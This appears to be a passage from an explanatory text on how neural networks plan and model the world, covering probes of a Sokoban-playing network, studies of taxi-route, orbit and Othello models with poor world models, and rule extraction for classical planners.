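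A network may also learn to plan without a separate model or search program. Bush and colleagues studied one trained by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network keeps a grid of activations that matches the 8 × 8 board and updates these activations three times before each move.

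The researchers count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. They first trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to either. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the board, so the network had computed much of this information itself.

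Together, the answers for all the squares form a map of intended routes. The routes grew over successive updates, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles, the network first formed a short but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the 15 extra updates made the routes more accurate.

To test whether the routes affect behaviour, the researchers built puzzles with a short and a long solution. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. If the network used these patterns as a plan, it should now take the long route.

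| Change | Long route taken, using the probes' patterns | Long route taken, using random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Player's route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Box's route | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. The results are good evidence that the routes guide the network's moves. The evidence that the network evaluates the routes is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which a bad route was replaced by a better one.

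The network also formed plans on boards with extra boxes, and on boards where walls appeared or disappeared during play. These tests changed the situation but not the goal. The network had only learned to put boxes on targets, and it might be unable to use the same knowledge to keep them off. So an agent can plan in detail and still be inflexible about its goal.

### Accurate forecasts from a poor model

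Planning for new goals requires a model that stays accurate when the agent does something unusual. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained language models on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. The models gave sensible routes between two places but did badly when they had to make detours. Taxi drivers mostly take sensible routes, so the directions may have contained too little about the streets where a detour leads. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese overview of world models, attributes the failure to the models having only verbal descriptions of journeys. That can't be the whole explanation, because the networks of Noroozizadeh and colleagues formed maps from lists of links alone.

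In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) then tested whether a network that predicts orbits had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity. They trained it on ten million simulated sequences of planets' positions, and its forecasts for new solar systems were nearly perfect. Before Newton, Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, using their geometric shape. Isaac Newton later explained them with a force that grows with the two masses and shrinks with the square of the distance, and his law also explains much besides orbits.

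They trained it further to report the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. The formulas made no physical sense, and the search found a different one for each of five groups of solar systems. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, which doesn't include distance. The search found the correct law when it used answers from a comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

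The test may be unfair about mass. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its mass, but the force on it is proportional to its mass. A network given only positions may therefore lack the information it needs to calculate the force. This doesn't explain the missing distance, which the network could calculate from the positions.

One could also reply that the test measures what the network learns easily afterwards rather than what it uses to forecast orbits. Vafa and colleagues chose this measure deliberately, because they think someone with a good model of the world should be able to extend it from a few new examples. Their results for the board game Othello support this view, since networks that did better on such tests also did better when they learned new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces.

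In Othello, the researchers also found a likely reason for the failures. When they trained a network to report the whole board, it often put pieces on the wrong squares, but the mistaken board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one. The network had recovered enough of the board to determine the legal moves, which its original training had rewarded it for predicting. MuZero's model could similarly keep only the information that matters for value.

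These failures aren't inevitable. The theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of long goals must encode the probabilities that govern its world, whereas the taxi and planet networks were trained on only one kind of prediction. A network's design also matters. In a simple task about moving along a line of five positions, Vafa and colleagues measured how consistently networks treated different routes to the same position. A network that updates a running memory scored 0.78 and a transformer 0.48, where 1 is perfect. They also cite work from 2023 in which researchers built Newton's laws of motion into a network's design, trained it on orbits, and recovered his law of gravity from it.

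### Turning a network's knowledge into rules

Some researchers extract explicit rules from a trained network and give them to an ordinary planning program. *Representation learning to act and plan* (Bonet and Geffner, 2026) describes a transformer that learned to judge whether a sequence of actions was possible in tasks such as stacking blocks. Each action in these tasks has conditions and effects. For example, picking up an object requires a free hand and leaves that hand full.

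The researchers added a test action for each basic fact, such as "the hand is free", which is possible only when that fact is true. They could work out the state of the world after a sequence from the network's predictions of which test actions were possible, and then use this to work out the conditions and effects of every action. Planning programs that used these rules solved all the test problems in both the blocks and sliding-tile tasks. This success depended on the network's design. On the blocks task, two more common designs did almost as well in training but were only 24% and 36% accurate on the test sequences.

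Rules like these work well when the goal changes. If one of them states that dangling string lets the cat get hold of it, a planner can exclude that action after the vet's warning. But the method assumes that the basic facts have names and that an action always has the same effects. Bonet and Geffner report mixed results for learning such rules from images. The cat in the running example ignores a moving string one time in five, so such a rule would often be wrong about it.
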